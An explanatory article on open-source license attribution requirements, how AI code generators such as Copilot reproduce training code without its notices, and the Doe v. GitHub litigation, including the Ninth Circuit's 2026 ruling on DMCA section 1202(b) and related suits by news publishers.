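# Open-source license attribution and AI code generators after Doe v. GitHub

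## Open-source licenses, attribution notices and AI code generators

Open-source software has published source code, the text that programmers write and read, which anyone may use, change and share. Its creators keep their copyright, so others need permission to copy the code. An open-source license gives everyone that permission in advance, for free. Most of these licenses require attribution, meaning that copies of the code must keep the author's name, the copyright notice and usually the license text.

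AI code generators, such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, write program code from a prompt or surrounding code. Their developers trained them on public code, much of it open source, and the tools can produce code that closely resembles the training material but omits its notices. Programmers sued over this in November 2022. On 16 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that leaving the notices out, as the programmers had described it, is not the "removal" of copyright information that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids. Authors can try other claims, many of which depend on the exact wording of the licenses and on what a generator does when it writes code.

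### What four common licenses require

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) lists the requirements a license must meet to count as open source. The license must allow modified versions and free redistribution, charge no royalty, and not exclude any person or field of work, including business. A software author may set conditions within those limits, and Judge Eric Miller noted in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that attribution is one of the most common.

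A few standard licenses govern a great deal of code. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, counts over 150 million developers and 518 million projects. In 2022 a programmer creating a new repository (a container for one project's files) there could choose from a menu of thirteen licenses. Under two of them, the owner gives up copyright altogether. The other eleven require attribution to the owner, a copyright notice and the text of the license, according to *Class Action Complaint* (Saveri, Williams and colleagues, 2022), one of the two filings that began the litigation.

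The MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 licenses are permissive. They require little beyond keeping notices, and a company may build the code into a closed-source commercial product. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a copyleft license, which means that anyone who distributes a work derived from GPL code must release that work under the GPL too. All four licenses require notices, but different acts trigger the requirement.

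*The MIT License*, as the Open Source Initiative publishes it, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software. Its one condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The condition applies to copies and does not mention distribution, so read literally it covers a copy on a private disk as well as one in a shipped product. It also covers portions of the software, but only "substantial" ones, a word the license does not define.

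*The 3-Clause BSD License*, also from the Open Source Initiative, applies its conditions to redistribution, with or without modification. Someone who redistributes source code must retain the copyright notice, the list of conditions and a disclaimer of warranty. Someone who ships only the binary, the compiled form that a computer runs, must reproduce the same items in the documentation or other accompanying materials. Private copying triggers neither duty. The license lacks MIT's "substantial portions" wording and does not specify how small a fragment still counts. A further clause forbids using the authors' names to endorse products derived from the code without their permission.

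The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), in the copy that SPDX publishes, is longer and more exact. Its conditions apply to reproducing and distributing copies of the work or of "Derivative Works". A distributor must give recipients a copy of the license and state in any modified files that they were changed. The source form of a derivative work must also retain every copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notice that applies to any part of it. If the original came with a NOTICE text file, the derivative work must include the relevant attributions from that file. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the license, explains that the file preserves attribution in some form within derivative works.

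The Apache License defines a derivative work as one that is based on the original and whose changes "represent, as a whole, an original work of authorship". The definition excludes works that merely link to the original's interfaces, such as a program that only calls an Apache-licensed function from outside. A program that incorporates the function and surrounds it with its own new code seems to fit the definition.

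The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL, 2007) attaches its main conditions to "conveying" code rather than "distributing" it. Conveying covers any copying or sharing "that enables other parties to make or receive copies". People may make, run and change GPL code without conditions as long as they do not convey it. Anyone who conveys it must put an appropriate copyright notice on each copy, keep the existing license and warranty notices intact, and give every recipient the license text. A modified version must also carry a dated notice of the change and be licensed as a whole under the GPL. Anyone who conveys a compiled program must also supply the source code or a way to get it.

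Two definitions in the GPL matter for code generators. To "modify" a work means to copy from or adapt all or part of it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so if taking ten lines needs no permission under copyright law, the GPL adds no duty. Under the definition of "convey", mere interaction with a user over a network, "with no transfer of a copy", is not conveying. That exception protects a company that runs GPL software on its own servers. It gives less protection to a company whose servers send code into a customer's editor, because the customer receives a copy of any GPL code in that text.

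| License | Private copy, never shared | Unmodified copy passed on | Modified version passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright and permission notices, on a literal reading | Copyright and permission notices | The same, if a substantial portion remains |
| BSD (3-clause) | No notice duty | Copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer | The same |
| Apache 2.0 | No notice duty | Copy of the license | Copy of the license, notices of change, existing notices, NOTICE attributions |
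| GPL version 3 | No notice duty | Copyright, license and warranty notices; copy of the license | The same, plus a dated notice of change and the GPL for the whole work |

### Why authors who charge nothing insist on notices

An author who gives code away earns no royalty, and credit may be the only return. A widely used library can bring its author work and standing, but only if other people can see who wrote it. According to the Open Source Initiative, users have a right to know who is responsible for the software they run, and authors in turn have an interest in protecting their reputations. The GPL's rule about marking changes also protects reputations by keeping users from blaming an earlier author for a later programmer's mistakes.

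Notices also make code traceable. If a researcher finds a security flaw in a widely copied function, a maintainer whose copy still has its header can look up the original project and find the repair. Without the header, the maintainer may not learn that the warning applies to their code.

Notices also tell users the license terms. Copyright applies whether or not a file mentions it, but someone who finds a function without its notice cannot see what the license permits or requires. Saveri and colleagues argue that a Copilot user has no way to know that any duty exists, whereas someone who found the same code in a public repository or a textbook would have found the license beside it. This matters more with copyleft code. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* describes the essence of the GPL freedoms as preventing proprietary enhancements to copylefted programs, and a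 company that does not know it holds GPL code may produce such an enhancement by accident. Authors also have a defensive reason to want notices kept, because the MIT and BSD notices contain the disclaimer of warranty, and a copy without the notice reaches its next user without the disclaimer.

### How a code generator produces code

Copilot and Codex run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to continue any text they receive.

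1. The developer collects code. Miller, summarizing the programmers' complaint, describes billions of lines of it, including code from "all available public GitHub repositories".
2. Software cuts the code into tokens, short pieces such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable's name.
3. During training the model receives a stretch of code and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that does come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.
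4. When a programmer types, an extension in the editor sends the surrounding code to a server as a prompt. The model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and goes on until it has a complete suggestion.

Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as how loops look, which names tend to go together, and how programmers usually open a file or sort a list. But the model also memorizes some training text, meaning it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. Its parameters make one particular sequence of tokens so probable after a certain opening that the model reproduces the sequence, even though it keeps no copy of the file in the ordinary sense. Repetition encourages memorization because training on a passage that appears in many repositories adjusts the parameters in the same direction many times.

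In an example from 2022, Saveri and colleagues gave Codex the first line of a JavaScript function named isEven, meant to test whether a number is even. Codex returned a ten-line function and three sample tests with their expected answers in comments. The last answer was two question marks. The same tests, including the question marks, appear in an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where the marks are a blank for the reader to fill in. The function matched Haverbeke's published solution except for line breaks, but Codex supplied no author, copyright notice or license. Many readers had stored their answers in public GitHub repositories, so the passage probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

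The question marks are good evidence of memorization, since a programmer writing those tests afresh would have no reason to type them. The complaint's next example is much weaker. Copilot, which used a modified version of Codex, answered the same prompt with a single line that checks whether dividing by two leaves a remainder. The lawyers traced that line to an online tutorial, *Mastering JS*, but most programmers would write the same line unaided, so the match is weak evidence of where it came from. The lawyers also warned that later training might change the results. Their examples establish that a generator could reproduce training code in 2022, but finding out how often generators do so requires measurement.

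For the same request, a search tool would instead look up the function in an index of stored files and return the file, or a passage with a link to it. The file still has its author's header, and the license file is in the same repository. If the header is missing from what the programmer receives, a person or program has removed it. A language model that answers from its parameters generates the function token by token without opening a stored file, and its output has no record of which training files made those tokens probable.

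Code generators tend to omit the header because it sits at the very top of the training files, or in a separate license file, while the programmer's prompt usually begins further down, at the first line of a function. The most likely continuation of that line is the body of the function. Saveri and colleagues blame the design, alleging that the companies never built or trained the tools to track authorship and license terms. Both explanations can be true, because a developer who knows that the mechanism loses notices can still choose whether to add something that restores them.

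The complaint describes Codex as a model that infers statistical patterns, but it also attributes the product's value to an ability "to locate and output" licensed material, which is close to describing a search engine. The difference later mattered legally, when the Ninth Circuit treated the output as new work that had never contained the notices.

### A running example

Take a 40-line function that converts dates from one format to another. Its author publishes it on GitHub under the MIT License, and the file opens with a header that contains the author's name, a copyright line and the MIT permission notice. A company trains a code generator on public repositories, this one among them. Some time later another programmer asks the generator for a date converter, and it responds in one of three ways, each time without the header:

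- (a) **Verbatim output:** the same 40 lines, character for character.
- (b) **Renamed output:** the same lines in the same order, with new names for the variables.
- (c) **Rewritten output:** different code that does the same job.

The verbatim output is a copy on any ordinary reading of the MIT License. If the 40 lines are the author's entire project, it is a copy of the whole. If they come from a library of 10,000 lines, the author has to argue that they are a "substantial portion", and the answer may depend on how much the library relies on them. The renamed output is more open to dispute. It performs the same steps and clearly resembles the original, but the MIT condition lacks BSD's phrase about redistribution "with or without modification". The author would answer that the license grants the right to modify subject to the same condition. The license probably imposes no obligation for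 the rewritten output, since copyright protects the way a programmer has written code, not the task it performs.

It also matters who makes the copy. The company delivers the code to the programmer's editor, and the programmer may then ship it in a product. Under the MIT wording, the first copy already triggers the duty. If the author had chosen BSD, Apache or the GPL, the duty would arise only when someone passed the code on, and the parties could dispute whether delivery to the editor counts as passing it on. The programmer never saw the header and so could not comply.

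### The lawsuits of November 2022

On 3 November 2022 two anonymous programmers, J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2, sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI and several affiliated companies in federal court in San Francisco. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of GitHub users, which one of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, put at "possibly millions" in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022). Two more programmers filed a similar suit a week later. The first complaint, *Class Action Complaint* (Saveri, Zirpoli and colleagues, 2022), alleged violations of the DMCA's protection for copyright management information, meaning the author's name, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany a work. It also alleged breach of the open-source licenses and of GitHub's terms and privacy statement, as well as unfair competition, fraud, negligence, interference with contracts and violations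 of California privacy law. It did not allege copyright infringement itself.

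## Removing a notice and omitting one: what the Ninth Circuit decided

Without an infringement claim, the programmers relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which forbids removing copyright management information (CMI). The dispute was over the meaning of "remove". An editor who crops a photographer's name off a print removes it, while a painter who copies the photograph by eye without the name only omits it. The Ninth Circuit had to decide whether a code generator that produces code without its license notice has removed the notice or only omitted it.

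### What section 1202(b) forbids

Congress enacted the section in 1998. Information counts as CMI only if someone conveys it in connection with copies of a work, as the author of the date converter did with the header. The MIT permission notice in that header qualifies because it sets out terms of use. Unless the copyright owner or the law allows it, no one may:

- **under (b)(1),** intentionally remove or alter CMI;
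- **under (b)(2),** distribute CMI, knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
- **under (b)(3),** distribute works or copies of works, knowing that someone has removed or altered CMI without authority.

All three prohibitions also require that the defendant know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that the act "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". To win under (b)(1), the author of the date converter would therefore have to prove that the company removed the header intentionally and without permission, and that it had reason to know the removal would lead to infringement or conceal it. Under (b)(3), the author would have to prove that the company distributed the code knowing that someone had removed the header, and that it had reason to know the distribution would lead to infringement or conceal it.

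A claim can fail for lack of that link. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose real-estate software dropped the identifying data from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they had no evidence that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the loss would lead to infringement. A general possibility of infringement was not enough. The programmers tried to meet this requirement in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Saveri, Young and colleagues, 2025), alleging that the missing notices hid the companies' own infringement and made it easier for Copilot's users to infringe.

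### How the claim reached the Ninth Circuit

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court first ruled on the case in May 2023. *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a summary of the litigation by the research project Knowing Machines, lists the (b)(2) claim among those he dismissed, along with a claim under section 1202(a), which covers false CMI. The (b)(2) claim fit the facts poorly because output without a notice contains no CMI to distribute. The claims under (b)(1) and (b)(3) went forward, but Tigar found that the programmers lacked standing to seek money because their examples showed the tools reproducing other people's code. They then amended the complaint to add examples of the tools reproducing their own code.

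The amended complaint met that objection but led to another. The programmers alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy and "even more often" a modification, meaning either a near-identical copy with trivial variations or a version that "recreates the same algorithm". In January 2024 Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not alleged identical copies, and in April, as Courthouse News reported, he refused to reconsider. The programmers amended the complaint again, but on 24 June 2024 Tigar dismissed the claim with prejudice, meaning that they could not replead it. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright suits, summarizes the order as holding that the section applies to identical copies and not to substantially similar ones, and that the complaint did not plausibly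 allege that GitHub had produced any identical copies. The claims for breach of contract survived.

A losing party must usually wait until a case ends to appeal. Federal law allows an earlier appeal on a controlling legal question if there is substantial ground for disagreement and an early answer may shorten the litigation. District courts had split over whether liability requires an identical copy, and on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified his order for immediate appeal. He also paused the rest of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders*. The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on 19 December.

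A three-judge panel heard argument in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. Amy Miller and Nick Robertson (2026) covered the hearing for the legal news service MLex under the headline *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel*. On 16 September, the panel of Judges Eric Miller, Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld unanimously affirmed the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Miller.

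### The nine-billion-dollar sum

The money at stake helps to explain why trade associations, publishers and digital-rights groups filed briefs in a dispute about missing comments in computer code. A person who wins under section 1202 may choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proving any loss. In November 2022 the programmers estimated that damages would exceed $9 billion, reasoning as follows:

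1. Microsoft had reported 1.2 million Copilot users in June 2022.
2. Suppose that each user received just one unlawful output.
3. Each such output violates the section three times, because it lacks the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms.
4. 1,200,000 × 3 = 3,600,000 violations, and 3,600,000 × $2,500 = $9 billion.

The multiplication is correct and uses the legal minimum per violation. At the maximum of $25,000, the same count would give $90 billion. The count is much less certain, because the plaintiffs assumed in the complaint that each user received one unlawful output and did not measure how many did. If one user in a hundred had received one, the total would be $90 million, at three violations each and the minimum amount per violation.

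Counting each output three times is also doubtful. Subsection (b)(3) forbids distributing a copy whose CMI someone has removed, and a single delivery to a single user looks like a single distribution, however many lines the header had. Counting each delivery once would reduce the $9 billion to $3 billion. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal district court in Pennsylvania treated one transmission of a photograph to many subscribers as one violation, because it counted the defendant's acts rather than the recipients. Copilot's makers would have more difficulty getting the same reduction, because the tool generates a separate output for each request.

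Even the lower figures are large compared with the damages for copyright infringement. Statutory damages for infringement normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful, regardless of the number of copies. If a generator delivered the date converter to 1,000 users without its header, its author could get at most $30,000 in statutory damages for ordinary infringement of that one work. Under section 1202, at one violation per delivery, the minimum would be $2.5 million, and the author would not have to prove that the company infringed the copyright. To get statutory damages for infringement, an author must also have registered the work in time, which few open-source programmers do.

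That difference gave the companies' supporters a strong practical argument. In CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that if any output resembling existing code could lead to a DMCA claim, the potential liability would suppress the development and use of AI. The programmers would answer that the section already limits liability by requiring a link to infringement, so a company with no reason to expect infringement would not be liable. But applying that limit usually requires examining what a company knew, and a defendant facing a ten-figure claim may settle before a court does so.

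### The case for the programmers

The programmers argued mainly against Tigar's rule that the copy must be identical. They pointed out that the word "identical" does not appear in the statute. It forbids removing CMI and distributing "copies of works" from which someone has removed it, and copyright law has long treated an imperfect copy as a copy. *Appellants' Opening Brief* cites *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), where Judge Learned Hand explained that copyright cannot stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Several district courts had already read section 1202(b) the same way. In 2024, one in Arizona held that the section's language does not require identical copies, and one in Washington, D.C., found nothing in it that requires "precise equivalence" between the original and the copy. A Texas court had reached a similar result in 2023.

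The programmers' most effective argument was that Tigar's rule would let wrongdoers strip notices with impunity if they made "just one cosmetic change to the original work". This is a real danger with code, because anyone can rename every variable in a 40-line function with a single editor command, and the function will run exactly as before. A rule that protects the verbatim output in the running example but not the renamed output would encourage copyists to rename variables.

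Four groups that represent authors and publishers filed a joint brief supporting the programmers: the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and STM, an international association of scientific publishers. Their members were also worried, because someone who copies a news article or journal paper can paraphrase a sentence as easily as a programmer can rename a variable. STM stressed that text is easy to alter and argued that the identicality rule conflicts with the statute's language and purpose and with international copyright treaties. The News/Media Alliance objected that GitHub was using small differences between copies and originals to excuse removing CMI on a massive scale.

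The treaty argument supports less than the groups wanted. The DMCA implemented the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which requires member countries to provide remedies against anyone who knowingly removes or alters electronic rights management information without authority. The treaty doesn't limit this protection to identical copies, so it counts against Tigar's rule. But it uses the same verbs as the American statute, "remove" and "alter", and leaves open whether a program that generates text without a notice has removed one.

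Not all scholars sided with the programmers on identicality. Bersh (2026), in a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposed that courts adopt the requirement for claims against large language models. Developers would then be liable only for outputs that exactly match training data. In Bersh's view, the removal is clear in those cases and avoiding it was technically feasible. Bersh compared this with the allowance Congress made for broadcasters when keeping CMI is technically infeasible or would cause financial hardship. Bersh wanted to leave the main dispute over generative AI to copyright law proper instead of having it decided by accident under section 1202. The proposal would have given the programmers a claim for the verbatim output, but a developer could escape liability through cosmetic changes, such as having the tool rename a variable or two.

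### The case against a general right of attribution

On appeal, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that section 1202(b) requires the actual removal or alteration of CMI from an existing work. They called the identicality rule a straw man and did not rest their defense on it. The programmers took this as a concession that Tigar had misread the statute, and asked for a reversal on that ground. But an appeals court may affirm a correct result for a different reason, and the companies' reason suited them better than Tigar's because it did not depend on how closely Copilot's output matched anyone's code.

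The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief with the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that the DMCA had not created a new right of attribution and that the court should not create one either (EFF, 2025). In its view, Section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, not when CMI is "simply missing from a new one". Because the claim did not depend on proof of infringement, a win for the programmers could have made people liable for damages for leaving an author's name off code they had every right to write.

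Federal copyright law supports the argument. In 1990, Congress expressly granted a right of attribution in section 106A of the Copyright Act, which lets the creators of certain paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs claim authorship of them. The Act has no equivalent for software. It would be odd for Congress to have drafted such a narrow right for artists and then, eight years later, to have used only the words "remove or alter" to give every author a broader one, with minimum statutory damages of $2,500 per violation.

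Authors Alliance (2025), a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, was wary of the programmers' theory. The group accepted in its brief that the section covers someone who strips CMI while unlawfully reproducing or distributing "exact copies or large excerpts". But it argued that the section does not cover a new adaptation, because its maker has removed nothing from a copy of the original and need not add CMI that was never there. An adaptation may still infringe copyright, but the original author would have to sue for infringement.

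These arguments are convincing when applied to a programmer who studies the date converter, closes the file and writes something similar. They are weaker when a tool returns the same 40 lines character for character, which few people would call an adaptation. To win on those facts too, the companies needed the court to consider how the tool made the copy and disregard how closely it matched the original.

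### The holding, step by step

The panel first had to decide whether the programmers had standing, which in federal court requires an actual injury or a real enough threat of one. The companies had told the court that the injuries were only hypothetical (Weld, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*). The panel disagreed and found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. According to Miller, the complaint alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, that this becomes more likely as the model grows, and that the tool had already reproduced "essentially verbatim" code by the named programmers. Standing allowed the panel to rule on their claim but did not establish that the DMCA guards against the risk they faced.

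On that question Miller ruled against them, with reasoning that runs in four steps:

1. **Removal needs something to remove.** A defendant violates the section by taking CMI off, or altering it on, an existing copy of a protected work.
2. **The complaint describes a tool that generates code.** In the programmers' own account, Copilot produces the "most statistically likely completion" of a prompt.
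3. **Code made in this way never had the notice.** Copilot does not open the author's file, delete the header and pass on the rest. It creates a new work that lacked the CMI from the beginning.
4. **So no one removed anything.** The claim under (b)(1) fails, and the (b)(3) claim fails with it, because a company cannot know that someone has removed CMI if no one has.

The third step is the most open to attack. Where Copilot returns a function verbatim, the programmers can fairly object that it is still their work, which they published with a notice and which now circulates without one. That objection treats the notice as attached to the work, whereas the panel treated it as attached to a particular copy, and a newly generated copy never had a notice to remove. The panel's reading fits the words "remove or alter" better, since both describe doing something to a thing that already exists. But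 that reading has an uncomfortable consequence. A company that deletes a header from a file may be liable, while a company whose model reproduces the same file from its parameters without the header is not liable for that output on the facts the programmers pleaded.

Whether that output infringes copyright is a separate question. A model's verbatim output could be an infringing copy, just as a short story typed out from memory is a copy. Lee, whose association had backed the companies, acknowledged in CCIA's account that the decision is not a blanket defense for AI-generated code.

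### What became of the identicality requirement

Tigar's rule came from a sensible point about evidence. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), an early case about an image search engine, a federal court in California held that section 1202(b) covers only removing CMI from the plaintiff's own product or original work. Later courts had to decide when they could infer removal from a finished product. If the defendant's product matches the plaintiff's exactly except for a missing name, someone probably copied it and removed the name. If the two differ, the defendant may have made the product separately and never handled a copy with the name on it.

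The law firm Vondran Legal reproduces a ruling that follows this reasoning. The judge quoted *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal*, a 2020 decision that found no violation "where the works are not identical", and explained that the differences between the products undercut any inference of removal. Holding otherwise, the judge wrote, would mean speculating that a defendant who omitted CMI must have removed it. In decisions like Tigar's, judges had turned this way of judging the evidence into a separate requirement.

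The Ninth Circuit based its decision on removal instead. CCIA quotes the rule that plaintiffs must allege that the defendants removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI is not enough without facts that show a removal. An exact match is neither necessary nor, by itself, sufficient. According to Lee, the court also recognized that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, so a work that is only substantially similar does not automatically fall outside the section.

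Suppose a rival website offers the date converter with the same 40 lines and the same misspelled comment, but without the header. Even without direct evidence of the deletion, a jury could infer from the misspelling that someone copied the file and cut off the header. The same resemblance is weaker evidence of removal when the code comes from Copilot, because the programmers' complaint attributed the resemblance to statistical patterns the model had learned. Evidence that Copilot had retrieved a stored file and cut off its header would better support a claim of removal.

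This approach also resolves the problem the programmers raised about cosmetic changes. A copyist who deletes the header and then renames the variables has removed CMI from an existing copy, and changing the code afterwards does not undo that. Under Tigar's rule, the copyist might have escaped liability. The programmers lost their claim, but the decision adopted a better rule for authors suing ordinary copyists than the one the programmers had appealed against.

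### The three outputs

The table applies the competing readings to the running example, with a human copyist in the last row for comparison. "Possible" means only that the claim gets past this issue. The author must still prove knowledge and the link to infringement.

| What happened to the date converter | Tigar's rule (June 2024) | The programmers' reading | The Ninth Circuit's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
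| Generator returns it verbatim, without the header | Possible | Possible | Fails, unless facts show a removal |
| Generator returns it with new variable names, without the header | Fails | Possible | Fails, unless facts show a removal |
| Generator returns different code that does the same job | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| A person copies the file, deletes the header and renames the variables | Fails | Possible | Possible |

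The Ninth Circuit was stricter than Tigar about verbatim output. An author who could show an exact match would have satisfied Tigar's rule, at least if 40 lines from a longer file count as an identical copy. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, an exact match is good evidence that the code came from the author, but it does not show that anyone removed a header from it.

The author loses on the renamed output under both rules, but for different reasons. Tigar would have compared the two texts and found that they differ. The Ninth Circuit would ask how the second text was produced and would treat the new names only as evidence of that.

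The programmers' claim was weakest for rewritten output. They counted a version that "recreates the same algorithm" as a modified copy, but copyright does not protect algorithms, so an author has no claim to a notice on code that shares nothing else with the original. Including such code in their definition made it easier for the companies to argue that the claim would cover independent work.

### The training theory the programmers forfeited

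The four-step argument concerns the generator's output, but the programmers also wanted to argue about its training data. *Appellants' Opening Brief* alleged at the very start that the companies had copied whole files of code and stripped them of CMI to train Copilot. This input theory does not have the gap that defeated the claim about outputs. A file in a public repository is an existing copy and its header is CMI, so a company whose software deleted that header while preparing the training data would have removed CMI.

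The companies answered that the programmers had no standing to challenge removal at the training stage and that the claim was moot in any case. The panel held that the programmers had forfeited the theory by failing to raise it properly in time, so it did not decide whether such a removal would violate the section. An appeals court reviews what the lower court decided and generally will not consider a theory that the losing side did not press there. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not sufficiently notified the court that they meant to pursue the theory.

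The only issue the programmers listed in their appeal brief was whether (b)(1) and (b)(3) impose an identicality requirement. That question is relevant to outputs, which may or may not match the original. It has little to do with training, because the company starts with the author's own file and no one needs to compare two versions to know whose code it is.

By forfeiting the input theory, the programmers also lost part of their argument about outputs. Subsection (b)(3) does not require the distributor to have removed the CMI itself, or the removal to happen at the moment of distribution. The programmers could have argued that the companies stripped the headers before training and then, through Copilot, distributed copies of the same code knowing that the headers were gone. But that argument needs a removal at the training stage, and they could not rely on one without the input theory.

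Some early accounts made the ruling sound broader than it was. Lee's article for CCIA has a headline about the Ninth Circuit saving AI training, but the panel declined to consider the claim about training. Law360 reported that the court had affirmed the dismissal of the "case", although the appeal concerned only the DMCA claim, while the two contract claims remained in the district court. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) described the decision's scope more accurately in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcoming it as the rejection of an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

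## Notice-removal claims the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit's decision blocks a section 1202(b) claim that relies only on a generator's output lacking a notice. It does not rule out a claim by an author who can prove that a company deleted the notice from a file before training, because the panel declined to consider that input theory. The programmers forfeited the theory for their own appeal, but no court had certified their proposed class, so the forfeiture does not bind other authors. A new plaintiff might also sue over coding agents, which open files and run commands for a programmer instead of only completing text.

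### Stripping headers from training files

*Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated* (Higginson, 2026), a Fifth Circuit opinion about a news app, cites three elements of a (b)(1) claim from *Fischer v. Forrest* (2020): the work carried CMI, someone removed or altered the CMI, and the removal was intentional. The date converter's author can easily prove the first element, since the file the company downloaded opened with the header. It is harder to prove that the company then deleted the header.

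Developers' own descriptions of their methods have helped news publishers' notice-removal claims. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the text of web pages for GPT-2, an early language model. Such programs keep the body of an article and discard the material around it, which often includes the byline and copyright line. A source file is already plain text, with the header inside it as a comment, so a company may train on the whole file without extracting anything. If a model fills the top of an empty file with the text of the GPL, its developer evidently left some notices in the training data.

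Some AI developers do remove copyright notices from code. OpenCoder's developers, who released the open code model in 2024, reported that more than 15% of its code files began with copyright notices, which they removed as repetitive and irrelevant to coding. A plaintiff needs this kind of evidence about the company being sued. The *Doe* programmers accused GitHub of removing notices too, according to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, but they never reached the stage of proving it.

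Many projects keep their terms in one license file at the top of the repository, which can make a removal claim harder. A company that collects only the code leaves that file behind without editing anything. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, the image-search case, the crawler had taken pictures from web pages without the surrounding text, and the court found no removal under (b)(1). An author whose header links to the license has a better argument, because section 1202(c) counts links to CMI as CMI, and Higginson accepted that a stable link to a page displaying such information could qualify.

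The plaintiff must also show that the company lacked authority to remove the notice. For training files, this is easiest to show under the MIT License, which, read literally, requires the notice even in a copy the company keeps on its own server. The GPL, BSD and Apache licenses don't require notices in private copies, so a company could argue that it had permission to delete the header from a copy it never shared.

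### The two kinds of knowledge

A plaintiff who proves deletion must also prove what the defendant knew. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, the Ninth Circuit read section 1202(b) as requiring that the defendant either removed the CMI intentionally or distributed the work knowing that someone else had removed it. Under that reading, the defendant must also have had reason to know that the removal would aid or hide infringement.

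The photographers in *Stevens* needed evidence that infringement was likely to follow from the removal, such as a pattern of past conduct that would have alerted the company, but they did not have to identify an infringement that had already happened. They had no such evidence, and they offered no specific evidence that losing the identifying data would make infringement harder to police.

A developer that strips headers because they are repetitive still removes them intentionally, so it has the first kind of knowledge. That motive does not excuse the removal if the developer also had reason to expect infringement. An author's best evidence would be an internal message showing that the developer expected the model to reproduce licensed code and wanted the notices gone. Complaints from authors whose code had already appeared in the output would also help.

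Code generators usually leave out the license notice even when it was in the training data, so the model's developer can argue that removing it before training did not enable infringement by users. To answer this, the code's author would need evidence that a model trained on the intact files would have supplied the notice more often.

### How judges have treated the input theory

The leading cases involve news articles, books and song lyrics. In *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, a news site alleged that OpenAI had used the text-extraction tools Dragnet and Newspaper to strip authors' names, titles and copyright notices from its articles. In November 2024, Judge Jed Rakoff let the (b)(1) claim against OpenAI proceed but dismissed the (b)(3) claim and the claims against Microsoft. He explained in February 2025 that the publisher had standing because its injury was similar enough to copyright infringement.

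Two weeks before Rakoff's order, Judge Colleen McMahon, in the same New York courthouse, had reached the opposite result, dismissing a suit by the news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet for lack of a concrete injury. The publishers had made nearly the same allegation and, like the programmers, did not sue for infringement. The Second Circuit heard their appeal on 18 March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and revived the case on 4 December, as Patton reported in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

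The vote was 2–1. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged an injury because OpenAI's removal of the CMI involved making unauthorized copies of their articles. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the CMI had stayed attached. The majority left open whether stripping CMI is an injury in itself, as Faisal reported in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (2026). Raw Story (2026) called the decision a major legal victory. The decision lets the publishers continue their case, but they still have to prove a violation.

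Open-source authors cannot use the majority's reasoning without adjustment because, unlike a news publisher that has licensed nothing and can call every copy unauthorized, they have authorized copying in advance. Under the GPL or BSD licenses, that permission covers private copies. An author using the MIT license can therefore most easily claim the injury in *Raw Story*, and only if the court reads the license literally.

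In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled on a motion to dismiss *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a suit by a publisher of technology and entertainment sites. Sookman (2025) reads the ruling as confirming that a claim for intentional removal of CMI can survive such a motion. Stein had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, would state a claim.

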